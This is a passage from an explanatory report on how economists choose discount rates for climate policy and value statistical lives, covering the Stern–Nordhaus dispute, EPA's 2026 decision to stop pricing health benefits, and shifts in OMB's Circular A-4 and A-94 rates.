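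A harder objection to answer is that people with a near-zero δ would save far more than anyone does. When Nordhaus lowered only δ in DICE, the world's net savings rate almost doubled and present consumption fell by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. He asked who should consume less, since it would hardly be fair to expect this of India and Africa.

Weitzman made the point with a family that lives on its wealth, earns a return of r and saves a share s of its income. Its wealth and consumption then grow at s × r. Putting that growth rate into the Ramsey equation gives:

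s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

With δ near 0 and η at 1, the family saves nearly all its income, whatever the return. With δ at 2%, η at 2 and a return of 6%, it saves a third. The first rate is so high partly because the family can grow richer only by saving. DICE also includes technical progress, which makes later people richer anyway, and there the savings rate doubles instead of approaching 100%, though even that is far from how any country behaves.

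Stern's supporters can reply that the world does save too little because, as Pigou argued, people undervalue the future. This position is consistent, but it commits them to far more than a climate policy. Nordhaus expected some of them to avoid this by using the low rate for climate policy alone and ordinary rates everywhere else. He thought this a roundabout way of forcing emissions down. If the aim is to keep warming below a dangerous level, he wrote, governments should adopt that limit directly, which would be cheaper and easier for the public to understand. Stern later came close to this advice in *The Global Deal*, where he asked how much to pay for a lower chance of severe warming.

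### Which market, and whose

An analyst who takes the discount rate from the market has to choose which market return to use. Short-term US government debt has returned about 1% a year after inflation, and shares about 7%. Weitzman explains that the right choice depends on how closely the project's payoff moves with the rest of the economy, which economists call beta. A project that pays off most when everyone is already rich should have to earn what shares earn, while one that pays the same in good times and bad should only have to earn what government debt earns.

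Most climate models, including DICE and PAGE, express damage as a percentage of output. Damage then grows in step with the economy, beta is 1, and the rate for shares applies. Weitzman considers this an accident of convenient modelling. Warming will mostly hurt the "outdoor" economy of farms, coasts and natural landscapes, which a century from now may depend little on progress in computing or medicines. Suppose beta is 0.5, and a climate project will pay $1 million in a century. Half of the payoff, discounted at 7%, is worth about $600 today. The other half, discounted at 1%, is worth about $185,000. Together they imply a single rate of 1.7%, close to Stern's. Weitzman used 0.5 to show how much the result depends on an assumption that few readers of these models would notice, and did not defend 0.5 as the correct value.

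Taxes further widen the choice of discount rates. If a factory earns 7% and tax takes 30% of that, its owner receives 4.9%. An analyst could use the 7% that capital produces or the 4.9% that persuades people to save rather than spend now. Nordhaus acknowledged that a realistic analysis would have to allow for taxes and risk premiums, but he set both aside.

A more basic objection is that market rates leave out people not yet born, who cannot buy or sell anything today. Weitzman, though otherwise unpersuaded by Stern's δ, conceded that Stern may have a point in doubting that such rates should be used to weigh the wellbeing of great-grandchildren. Sterner and Persson go further in *An Even Sterner Review*, citing David Hume's rule that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". They argue that if observed rates settled δ and η, there would be no point in the ethical exercise.

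This objection defeats the version of the market argument that takes people's own impatience as a guide for governments, but Nordhaus's original argument doesn't depend on impatience. If ordinary investments would leave people in 2126 with $13 million and the climate measure would save them only $1 million, even someone with a δ of zero should prefer the investments. However, the investments are a real alternative only if someone would make them and the proceeds would reach the people whom warming harms. A government that declines to spend $100,000 on emissions may cut taxes instead, and taxpayers may spend the money on holidays. Each generation in between would also have to leave the fund alone, and the last would have to hand it over.

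Nordhaus's market-based rate changed over time. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* gives the default settings of his 2016 model as a δ of 1.5% and an η of 1.45, for a discount rate of about 3.1%. In 2017, according to an obituary in Business Standard, he put the optimal tax at $30 per tonne of CO2 and said the right figure could be anywhere from $6 to $93. The standard run of 2006 had given less than $5. Inflation, the passing of a decade and other changes to the model account for some of the rise. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, revised the discount rates again along with much of the climate science, and reported another major increase in the social cost of carbon and a lower optimal temperature. His willingness to revise is a strength of the approach, since he treated r as something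 to learn about, but it also means that "the market rate" in any given analysis is an estimate from a particular time.

### Paying to avoid catastrophe

Weitzman thought both sides should have focused on the small chance of ruin rather than on the most likely damage and how to spread its cost over time. Climate projections in 2007 put average warming at 2.8°C over the following century, with a roughly 3% chance that it would exceed 6°C. The Earth has not been that hot for tens of millions of years, and no one knows how such heat would affect farming or ecosystems.

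His formal argument starts from a bell curve of possible growth rates. If economists knew the curve's average and spread exactly, disasters would be so rare that they would add little to the expected value of a future dollar. In practice, economists must estimate both from limited experience, and allowing for error in those estimates thickens the extremes of the curve, making disasters more likely. An extra dollar is also worth far more to people whose economy has collapsed. Weitzman showed that, in the standard models, as the collapse becomes more severe, the value of that dollar rises faster than the probability of the collapse falls. The expected value of one guaranteed extra dollar in the future is then infinite, whether δ is 0.1% or 2%.

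The case for cutting emissions then resembles the case for fire insurance, which people buy although they don't expect a fire. Weitzman suspected that this fear was the real motive behind the Review, and that Stern's team had included it indirectly by choosing low values of δ and η. He thought Stern might turn out to be right for the wrong reasons. Stern's team disagreed in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2007), which repeated their complaint that critics gave too much attention to the formal models.

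An infinite value is a sign that the method has broken down, and it cannot tell a government how much to spend. Other risks may have fat tails too. Weitzman himself asked how the danger from warming compared with the dangers of artificially cooling the planet, expanding nuclear power, or a sudden leak of buried CO2. His practical advice was closer to Nordhaus's ramp than to Stern's programme. He thought governments should tighten emissions limits steadily for ten or twenty years, spend substantially on detecting early signs of disaster, and then decide whether to do more.

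Dietz and Stern, replying to their critics, called waiting for better information "precisely the wrong strategy". One of Weitzman's own observations supports them. He noted that at then-current emission rates, greenhouse gases would reach 550 parts per million within about half a century, and that exceeding this level would be essentially irreversible. Waiting is valuable only if the warning comes early enough to act on, and Weitzman admitted that it might not. How early it would come is a factual question, unlike the choice of δ.

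### When nature becomes scarce

Sterner and Persson showed that one can accept Nordhaus's discount rate and still reach something like Stern's policy. Like Heal, they start from the point that economic growth will not supply more of everything, and whatever becomes relatively scarce rises in price. They compare this with domestic service. Average incomes have risen enormously over the past century or two, but no larger share of households employs a maid, because maids' wages have risen too.

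Sterner and Persson put this effect into DICE. They assumed that people get 10% of their wellbeing from environmental goods, and that these goods are hard to replace (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). At that value, the price of environmental goods rises with the square of the ratio of manufactured to environmental goods. Following the Review, they also doubled the model's damage from 2.5°C of warming to about 2% of output, to include harm that has no market price.

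If the economy grows 2% a year, people will have about seven times as many manufactured goods after a century. If the amount of nature stays the same, its price will rise about 52-fold. A piece of nature worth $1 million at today's prices would then be worth $52 million, and its loss in a hundred years, discounted at 5% a year, would count for about $400,000 today. Without the price change, it would count for $7,600.

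In the full model, CO2 exceeded 600 parts per million by 2100 with Nordhaus's discounting alone, and warming eventually passed 3.5°C. With Stern's δ, the concentration stayed just under 450. With Nordhaus's discounting and rising prices for nature, it also reached about 450, and warming was only slightly above 2°C. Emissions cuts in that case were smaller than with Stern's δ in the first decades and larger later.

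The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. When Sterner and Persson raised it from 0.5 to 1, the price of nature rose only in step with income. DICE already allows for that by making damage proportional to output, so emissions returned to roughly Nordhaus's path. They acknowledged that the elasticity is hard to estimate for such broad categories of goods, and harder still for a century from now. They argued for a low value because they expected the goods that are hardest to replace, such as clean water and pollination, to dominate the total as they become scarce. Researchers can at least study how people replace one good with another, so this dispute has a better chance of progress than the one over δ.

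## Pricing the risk of death: measure it, adjust it or refuse

Researchers have far more evidence on the value of a statistical life (VSL) than on δ, because people trade money against danger all the time. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) cites an OECD review that compared 277 studies covering 49 countries. The evidence has not settled whether analysts should use the same value for everyone, and some critics think analysts should not price the risk of death at all.

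### What wages reveal

Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones, because employers have to attract people who could work elsewhere. Economists estimate how much more with a regression, a statistical method that separates the effect of danger from other influences on pay:

ln(wage) = a + b × risk + c × (other influences) + error

Here risk is the yearly number of deaths per 100,000 workers, and the other influences include education, experience, industry and region. The coefficient b is roughly the fraction by which pay rises for each extra yearly death per 100,000 workers.

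Suppose b is 0.002 and a worker earns $60,000 a year. The worker then earns $120 more a year for each extra 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Across 100,000 such workers, that extra risk means $12 million more in wages and, on average, one more death a year, so the VSL is $12 million. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, also use an average VSL of $12 million, in 2022 dollars. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt Law School, has worked on these estimates since the 1970s.

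The estimate is reliable only if the regression accounts for the other influences on pay. Roofers and loggers also work in bad weather and do heavy physical work, and some of their extra pay is for that. If b is too high by 0.001, a tenth of a percent of pay, then half of the $12 million reflects something other than danger. In 1998 Peter Dorman and Paul Hagstrom added more information about each industry to the regression and found good evidence of extra pay for danger only among union members.

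Leaving out a worker's skill can cause the opposite error. People who could earn a lot often give up some of that pay for a safer job that still pays well, which makes the extra pay for dangerous work look smaller than it is. In 2012 Kniesner, Viscusi and two colleagues dealt with this by following the same workers over time. Earlier estimates of the value of a statistical life had run from about zero to almost $30 million, and theirs fell between about $4 million and $10 million.

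Workers also misjudge risk. Suppose a job adds 4 deaths per 100,000 workers, but the workers believe it adds 2, and they demand an extra $240. Dividing $240 by the true risk gives a VSL of $6 million, while dividing it by the risk they perceived gives $12 million, which is the better guide to how much they value safety. Even well-informed workers may be a poor sample, since people who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs.

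Publication bias is probably the most serious problem with wage studies. A negative VSL makes no sense, so a researcher who finds one will suspect a mistake and may never publish it, while an estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible. Chris Doucouliagos, T. D. Stanley and Margaret Giles calculated in 2012 that correcting for this would cut the average VSL from these studies by 70% to 80%, which would turn $12 million into about $3 million. Viscusi found a much smaller bias in studies that use the US government's full count of deaths at work, and the $12 million already includes his correction. Both corrections are estimates of how many results went unpublished, and they differ enough to change whether many regulations' benefits exceed their costs.

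Economists also estimate the VSL from what people spend on safety. Kniesner and Viscusi collected such estimates and converted them to 2022 dollars. The estimate from motorcycle helmets is $2.9 million, while those from seat belts range from $3.8 million to $17.2 million, depending on what the researchers assumed about the time and discomfort of wearing one.

Surveys can reach people outside the workforce, and some researchers now ask whether AI models could stand in for the respondents. Researchers typically ask people how much they would pay to lower their risk of death by a stated amount. Many would pay about the same for a small reduction as for a large one. If they would pay $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $5 million, but if they would pay the same $50 to remove a risk of 5 in 100,000, it is $1 million. The result therefore depends partly on the size of the reduction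 the researcher chose to ask about.

Agencies turn this range into a single default value. EPA's guidelines recommend $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, based on 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991. That is about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars, and EPA's analysts also raise it as incomes grow. The Department of Transportation based its figure on nine newer wage studies and adjusts it every year for prices and earnings. Its value is $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. A measure costing $12.5 million for each death it prevents would therefore pass at the Department of Transportation but fail at EPA, unless EPA's adjustment for income growth raised its value to at least $12.5 million.

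### One value for everyone

US agencies generally give every adult the same VSL, and Kniesner and Viscusi support this in most cases. If a rule reduces risk for the whole population, the average VSL reflects what that population would pay for the reduction. They also consider it fair to use the same rate of exchange between money and risk for everyone.

The wage data show that people value risk differently at different ages. The VSL is $6.1 million at age 18, rises to $14.3 million at 46 and falls to $9.4 million at 62, roughly following income over a lifetime. Using $12 million for everyone overstates the VSL of the youngest and oldest workers and understates it for those in between.

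Whether a single value helps poorer people depends on who pays for the protection. Suppose again that each person in a group would pay only $40 for a 1-in-100,000 cut in risk. If a regulation makes them buy that cut for $100, through higher prices for example, each of them is $60 worse off by their own judgement. If a factory owner pays instead, each of them is $40 better off. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used this reasoning to argue that a uniform VSL can harm the people it is meant to respect. The argument applies better to drinking water, where customers pay for the treatment, than to air pollution, where the people protected often don't pay.

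### Counting years instead of lives

Preventing the death of a 20-year-old usually adds more years of life than preventing that of an 80-year-old. Analysts who want to count this difference use the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY), which spreads a VSL over the years a person can expect to live:

VSLY = r × VSL / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Here L is the remaining life expectancy in years. For a 40-year-old with 39 years left, a VSL of $12 million and a discount rate of 3% give a value of $526,000 per year of life. The value is $308,000 at 0% and $905,000 at 7%, so the dispute over discounting also affects the price of a year of life.

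The table compares four ways of valuing the same small cut in risk, with values in millions of 2022 dollars. The last two columns assume life expectancies of 77 years at birth, 58 at age 20, 39 at age 40 and 21 at age 62.

| Age | One average | Wage data for that age | Every remaining year worth the same | Same, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 12.0 | none | 23.6 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 6.1 (at 18) | 17.8 | 14.4 |
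| 40 | 12.0 | 14.3 (at 46) | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 62 | 12.0 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 8.1 |

The methods differ most for the young. Counting remaining years of life gives a 20-year-old a higher value than the average, while wage data give an 18-year-old about half the average. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the VSL for children, which Kniesner and Viscusi criticise as inconsistent with the wage evidence. But children don't choose jobs, and the evidence from parents is mixed. One study of car seats implies a VSL of $1.4 million for a child under five, while another gives $6.4 million to $11.5 million.

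Wage data don't support a constant value per year of life either. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the value of a statistical life year (VSLY) averages $516,000, peaks at $686,000 at age 54, and is higher at 62 than at 39. People with fewer years left seem to value each year more. Kniesner and Viscusi recommend the VSLY mainly for very short extensions of life, such as a drug that gives dying patients a few more months.

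EPA tried an age adjustment in its analysis of the Clear Skies proposal, a plan by George W. Bush's administration to cut pollution from power plants. Alongside its main estimate, the agency published an alternative that valued people over 70 at $2.3 million and younger people at $3.7 million, a 37% reduction taken from a British survey. Many of the people cleaner air would save were over 65, so the adjustment lowered the plan's benefits considerably. Critics called it the "senior death discount", and in May 2003 EPA administrator Christine Todd Whitman announced that the agency would stop using it. Kniesner and Viscusi write that the approach did not reappear until 2022.

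The British survey gave EPA some evidence for a lower value, but the protest was about whether a government should act on such evidence. The wage data could not have settled the matter, because they stop at age 62. Epidemiologists can study how much pollution shortens its victims' lives, but that question got lost in the dispute. If polluted air mostly kills people who would have died within weeks, a full VSL overstates the benefit of cleaning it, whatever the victims' ages.

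### Poorer countries, lower values

The same problem caused an international dispute in 1995, during work on the second report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. A chapter led by the economist David Pearce added up estimates of the damage from global warming. The underlying studies valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and one in a poor country at a tenth to a fifteenth of that, because people in poor countries can pay less to avoid risk.

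Aubrey Meyer, a musician who had founded a small campaign group, the Global Commons Institute, organised the opposition. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, rejected the idea that the value of a life depends on income. Pearce and his co-authors refused to rewrite the chapter, but governments control the wording of the summary for policymakers, which states that there is no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

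Pearce's side had a reasonable point about measurement. A poor country's government that spent $1.5 million to prevent one death would have to give up clinics and clean water that could prevent many more. That is a good reason for it to use a low VSL when it spends its own citizens' money. It does not follow that the rich countries causing most of the warming should use the low VSL when they decide how much harm to do to people who never agreed to it.

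The chapter's method also didn't account for a dollar being worth more to poorer people. Suppose country A has a tenth of country B's income per person, so its VSL is $150,000 and B's is $1.5 million. If η is 1, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in A, so A's VSL is multiplied by ten and a death counts the same in both countries. If η is 2, the multiplier is 100 and a death in A counts ten times as much as one in B. Pearce and two of his co-authors, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, published such weights in 1997.

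Climate economists already use η to give less weight to money that goes to richer descendants. An analyst who does this but adds up dollars from rich and poor countries without weights is adjusting for differences in wealth between generations but not between people alive today.

### Refusing the price

Other critics object to putting any price on the risk of death, even one that economists could measure perfectly. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981), the political scientist Steven Kelman argued that an act, such as keeping a promise, can be right even if its costs exceed its benefits. He added that pricing a thing can lower its value, because people who call life priceless partly mean that it is not for sale.

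The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed the second idea in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways, and that a price suits things they are content to use and exchange. Someone who gave up a friendship for a large enough sum would have misunderstood friendship. On this view, no common scale measures both life and money (they are "incommensurable"). Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling made a similar case for general readers in *Priceless* (2004). They also argued that the phrase "statistical life" hides the fact that particular people will die, even if nobody can name them in advance.

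A separate objection is that people exposed to a risk may not have consented to it. A roofer agreed to a contract and receives extra pay, while a child living near a power plant agreed to nothing and isn't paid. Anderson also thinks it a mistake to read the wage as workers' private valuation of their own lives, because many take dangerous jobs when they feel responsible for supporting a family. Kelman pointed to the difference between what people would pay to gain something and what they would demand to give it up. A poor family may be able to pay only $40 for cleaner air, but if it has a right to clean air, the relevant amount is what it would accept to give it up. That could be far more than $40, and the family could refuse any sum.

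Critics concerned about distribution object that a sum of money doesn't show who bears the risk. If a waste incinerator causes the same number of deaths wherever the city puts it, a single VSL assigns the same mortality cost to every site. Land is cheaper in poor districts, so the total cost will usually be lowest there.

### Any decision implies a price

Defenders of the VSL answer that nobody can avoid pricing risk. An agency that rejects a $60 million rule expected to prevent four deaths has acted as if preventing a death were worth less than $15 million. If it then adopts a $100 million rule that also prevents four, it has acted as if preventing a death were worth at least $25 million. Choosing the cheaper rule instead would have prevented as many deaths and left $40 million for something else. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could prevent 60,000 more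 deaths a year by spending the same money on more effective measures.

Heinzerling replied that many of the most expensive measures in their data had never taken effect, so less wasted money could be redirected than the figure suggested. Anderson's account suggests another answer, that a price inferred from a decision need not be the reason for it. People who spend a fortune rescuing a trapped miner are not stating what they think a miner is worth, and they may not feel bound to spend the same on the next risk.

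These answers weaken the argument from implied prices but do not settle when to stop spending. American air pollution law shows how hard that is to decide without a price. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that Congress mostly chose not to weigh the cost of cleaner air against the money value of health. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national limits for common pollutants that protect health with an adequate margin of safety, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not consider costs when it sets them.

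For cancer-causing and other hazardous pollutants, the 1970 act also demanded a margin of safety. Many of these pollutants were so potent that zero seemed the only safe limit, and EPA issued just eight standards in 20 years. In 1990 Congress told EPA to instead require the emission levels that the best-controlled plants already achieve. Regulators can set these limits without a VSL, although they still consider the cost of the equipment. But because the limits depend on what plants can achieve, a deadly pollutant that is hard to control may get a weak one.

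### EPA stops counting the money value of cleaner air

Executive orders, rather than the Clean Air Act, require EPA to estimate the costs and benefits of its major rules. For decades those estimates included the deaths a rule would prevent, multiplied by a VSL. This figure usually made up most of the total. When EPA tightened its limit on fine particles (PM2.5) in 2024, it predicted up to 4,500 fewer early deaths in 2032 and up to $46 billion in net health benefits. Valued at $10 million each, 4,500 prevented deaths come to $45 billion.

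On 12 January 2026, EPA released a final rule on new gas turbines, mostly for power plants. The accompanying *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gives EPA's reasons for no longer putting a dollar value on the health gains from less PM2.5 and ozone. EPA argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It listed several uncertainties, including how deaths rise with pollution, the valuation of deaths, discount rates and income growth.

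EPA also objected to a shortcut that multiplies tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton. A ton released upwind of a large city does more harm than one released over empty land, so the average can be badly wrong for any single rule. EPA also thinks that health effects become less certain as the air gets cleaner, and may in future separate benefits above the national limits from those below them. The agency will keep estimating tons of pollution and plans to price health effects again when it is "confident enough in the modeling".

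Hubbell and Krupnick, who work at the research institute Resources for the Future, answered each point within weeks. Hubbell led the EPA team that built BenMAP, the agency's software for estimating health benefits, so he is partly defending his own work. Hubbell and Krupnick show that EPA had not hidden its uncertainty. BenMAP reports a range for both the number of deaths and their value, and EPA had also published results under different assumptions about the effect of pollution. The agency's guidelines call for a central estimate and a range.

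In air pollution rules, an "adequate margin of safety" is a policy judgement and does not mark a level below which pollution is harmless. Expert reviews have repeatedly supported a straight-line relation between PM2.5 and deaths, with no safe threshold, and some recent studies find that each extra unit does more harm at low concentrations than at high ones. The shape of the relation is uncertain at the lowest levels, which justifies a wide range of estimates for the benefits of cleaner air but not a value of zero.

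EPA had also complained that most of the benefits of many air rules came from cutting PM2.5 and ozone, even when the rules targeted other pollutants. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that an analysis should count every effect of a policy, intended or not. The 55-mile-per-hour speed limit of 1974 was meant to save fuel but also reduced road deaths.

Their defence of the VSL is weaker. They cite five decades of studies, expert reviews and use by governments of both parties as evidence that its uncertainties are acceptable. This shows that many institutions accept the number, but publication bias could have affected the studies throughout those decades. However, researchers who disagree about publication bias are arguing over whether the VSL is nearer $3 million or $12 million, and none of them proposes zero.

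The strongest part of the reply is that EPA still puts dollar figures on uncertain costs. For the turbine rule, it estimated net savings to industry of $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate and $6 million to $27 million at 7%. These figures depend on forecasts of how many efficient turbines companies will build, how often they will run them, and what gas will cost. They also depend on discount rates, which EPA had just listed among its reasons for distrusting the health figures. EPA admitted that its turbine data might not represent the future, but still published dollar ranges. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, told Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency could publish such ranges for health benefits too.

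The turbine analysis also counts the fuel savings from efficient turbines over 30 years, but the extra nitrogen oxides they emit only until 2032.

### How this differs from the ethical refusal

EPA no longer multiplies deaths by dollars, which resembles what Heinzerling and Anderson asked for. But they object to weighing lives against money in a single calculation, and EPA still does that calculation, with compliance costs counted in full and health left out. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the environmental law scholar Richard Revesz says that leaving out the money value makes health effects easier to ignore.

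A critic who rejects prices can still ask for a forecast of deaths and illnesses next to the costs, so that officials and voters can decide for themselves. The turbine analysis describes the diseases in words and reports pollution in tons, which few readers can convert into deaths. EPA's reason also differs from Anderson's. EPA says that the estimates are not yet good enough, which better research could fix, but no research could answer Anderson's objection.

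Arnold & Porter considers the public reaction overheated because EPA did not set the turbine limits by comparing costs with health benefits, and because courts don't enforce the executive orders. This is a fair description of the turbine rule, but it fits the next major case less well.

### What later rules left out

In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic metals from coal- and oil-fired power plants. Hart-Curran (2026) explains in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* that EPA now reads the law as letting it weigh costs against health risk when deciding whether a stricter limit is "necessary". That comparison therefore became part of the legal argument.

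| Effect, 2028 to 2037 | EPA's 2024 analysis of the stricter limits | EPA's 2026 analysis of the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | costs $790 million | saves $670 million |
| Health effects of PM2.5 and ozone | gains $260 million | no figure |
| Climate effects of CO2 | gains $130 million | no figure |
| Mercury and other toxic metals | weight only | weight only |

EPA got further with the health estimate than the empty cells suggest. The contents pages of its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) list maps of how the repeal would change PM2.5 and ozone across the country, and a diagram of how BenMAP turns such changes into health effects. EPA stopped before estimating any deaths, but it did forecast about 1,500 more pounds of mercury in 2035, an increase of 23%.

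Restoring the missing prices would probably not have changed the result, but leaving them out made a disputed trade-off look like a saving with no losses. In the 2024 analysis, the gains that could be priced came to $390 million, about half of the cost. The two analyses use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but on these figures the repeal saves more than it loses. EPA under Biden had defended the limits on other grounds, including the falling cost of pollution controls and the benefits of less mercury, which it never priced.

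For larger rules, the omission can reverse the result. Two Resources for the Future papers examined such repeals. *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards* found that repealing greenhouse gas limits for power plants, as proposed, would do more damage to health than companies would save, even before counting harm to the climate. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, estimated that repealing the standards for cars and power plants would forgo about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air. That estimate depends on the VSL that EPA has stopped using, and Hubbell is one of the paper's three authors.

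The practice has also spread beyond PM2.5 and ozone. A commentary in Mother Jones that is strongly critical of EPA lists rules on vehicles, wood products and tests for heavy trucks, and says the agency now also assigns no benefit to cutting nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide or greenhouse gases. Environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the mercury repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2026. The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) expects the central question to be whether an agency may lawfully leave out health benefits that it knows how to estimate. Neither side had filed substantial arguments when the article appeared in June.

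## Letting officials or experts set the values

A treasury choosing between a bridge and a hospital needs values for δ and η, even while economists disagree about them. Most governments therefore have one office choose default values for everyone. An analyst who doesn't want to settle a moral dispute alone can use those values and name the office that chose them, and an AI model can do the same.

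### The case for deferring

Shared values make analyses comparable. Suppose two departments each propose a $1 million project that will return $3 million in 30 years. At a 3% discount rate the return is worth $1.24 million today, and at 7% it is worth $394,000. If each department picks its own rate, the government may fund one project and reject an identical one.

Officials can also be held accountable for a default they set. When the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised its guidance on regulatory analysis in 2023, it received 4,498 public comments and had nine outside experts review the draft, according to its response to the comments (OMB 2023). Legislators can question the officials responsible, and voters can replace the president who appointed them. Nobody is accountable in this way for a discount rate that a language model picks from its training data.

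An AI model could use the stated jurisdiction's default values and say so beside the result. For example, it could write "discounted at 3% and 7%, the rates in OMB's 2003 guidance, which the US government reinstated in 2025". Readers who disagree with the rates would then know who set them.

Citing an official source for a value does not justify it. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, warned that citing OMB is not enough to justify a discount rate, even for a federal agency. Courts may overturn an agency's analysis because of its discount rate, so the agency needs economic evidence for that rate.

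### The American rates since 2003

OMB's guidance, Circular A-4, tells federal agencies how to analyse their regulations. The September 2003 edition asked them to calculate results at discount rates of both 7% and 3%. The 7% was an estimate of the average return on private investment, which matters when a regulation's costs displace investment in factories and machinery. The 3% was roughly what long-term government bonds had paid after inflation over the previous 30 years, and OMB used it to represent how people trade spending now against spending later. Both rates came from markets, as Nordhaus preferred, but they are far apart.

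In April 2023 OMB proposed replacing its 2003 discount rates with a single rate of 1.7%, which it raised to 2% in the final version of 9 November, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In a law firm's summary, Bergeson and Hutton describe the method as almost identical to the 2003 one, with newer numbers. Interest rates had fallen, so the move from 3% to 2% mostly reflected new data rather than a new moral position.

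Dropping the 7% rate changed the method more. OMB now wanted agencies to convert lost investment into the consumption it would have produced, then discount everything at one rate. Economists call this conversion technique the shadow price of capital. The discount rate fell in steps for effects in the distant future, from 2.0% until 2079 to 1.1% for the years 2164 to 2172.

Agencies had little time to use the new edition, which applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which told OMB to revoke the new edition and bring back the 2003 one. The order gives no reason for preferring the older discount rates. It also requires agencies to identify ten regulations for repeal for each new one.

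The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 governs regulatory analysis in 2026. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) describes the return to it. EPA used discount rates of 3% and 7% in its January 2026 analysis of gas turbines.

The table shows what each set of rates implies for damage a century from now.

| Guidance | Discount rate | Status in 2026 | Worth today of preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years |
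|---|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4, 2003 | 3% and 7% | in force | $52,000 and $1,150 |
| Draft revision, April 2023 | 1.7% | never adopted | $185,000 |
| Circular A-4, November 2023 | 2%, lower after 2079 | withdrawn | more than $138,000 |

### Finding the right default

Even within one government, an analyst can pick the wrong official number. OMB also publishes Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programmes. OMB's director, Russell Vought, revoked the circular's 2023 edition in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) and restored the 1992 edition, whose usual rate is 7%. He kept a separate appendix of rates that OMB updates every year.

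The appendix for 2026 gives real discount rates from 1.1% for three years to 2.0% for 20 or 30 years. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) states that these rates do not apply to regulatory analysis or to the benefit-cost analysis of public investment. They are for narrower questions, such as whether an agency should lease or buy a building, and which of several ways to reach the same goal is cheapest.

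An AI model could easily make this mistake because the appendix is recent, official and titled "discount rates". The 30-year figure happens to match the 2% rate in the withdrawn Circular A-4, so a model with outdated information and a model that read the wrong current document could give the same wrong answer. An analyst who asks for "the US government's discount rate" also has to specify the kind of decision and the date.

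Ordinary software has already fallen behind official discount rates. EPA's COBRA program estimates the health benefits of cleaner air. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites, reports that on 30 September 2025 EPA told staff to use rates of 7% and 3%. The program still defaulted to 2%, so staff had to enter the rates by hand. An AI model trained mostly on documents from 2024 could also use the outdated 2% rate, without a help page to correct it.

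EPA and the Department of Transportation use different values of a statistical life, so an AI model should name the agency as well as the country its value comes from.

### What the reviewers disputed

Two of the peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Cordes, an economist at George Washington University, have published their comments. Both thought the 1.7% rate was too precise. They also distrusted the period it was based on, because the Federal Reserve had held interest rates down for years and might not keep doing so.

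They drew different conclusions from this. Viscusi recommended 2% as the main rate, with results at 3% alongside. He reasoned that 3% would be the better estimate if interest rates rose again, and that it would let readers compare new analyses with 20 years of old ones. He also hoped that a guideline that included both rates would survive a change of government. Cordes suggested 3% as the main rate, with 2% below it and 4% or 5% above. OMB moved to 2% but did not add the higher rates.

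Cordes also questioned the falling long-term rates. He accepted that published research gives them some support, but their level and shape depend heavily on assumptions, and he thought OMB had given little justification for the steps it chose.

The sharper dispute concerned η. The revision allowed agencies to give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer household, using an η of 1.4. A dollar would then count as about $2.64 for a household with half the median income and 38 cents for one with twice the median. Cordes wanted agencies to present unweighted costs and benefits and to show separately who gains and who pays. He wrote that weighing the two was "best left to decision-makers and the political process".

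Viscusi considered the weights arbitrary and the worst part of the revision. He argued that US agencies already favour poorer people by using one average VSL. For workers at the 10th percentile of income, he put that average at 1.9 times the value implied by their own income. This shows that some redistribution already happens, but not how much there should be.

Officials who want expert backing can usually find some. Both reviewers praised much of the draft, and OMB quoted them among its supporters. It also cited a letter in favour from 102 economists. But Viscusi reports that every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis agreed that the new Circular fell short of a generally accepted economic approach.

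### The British rate

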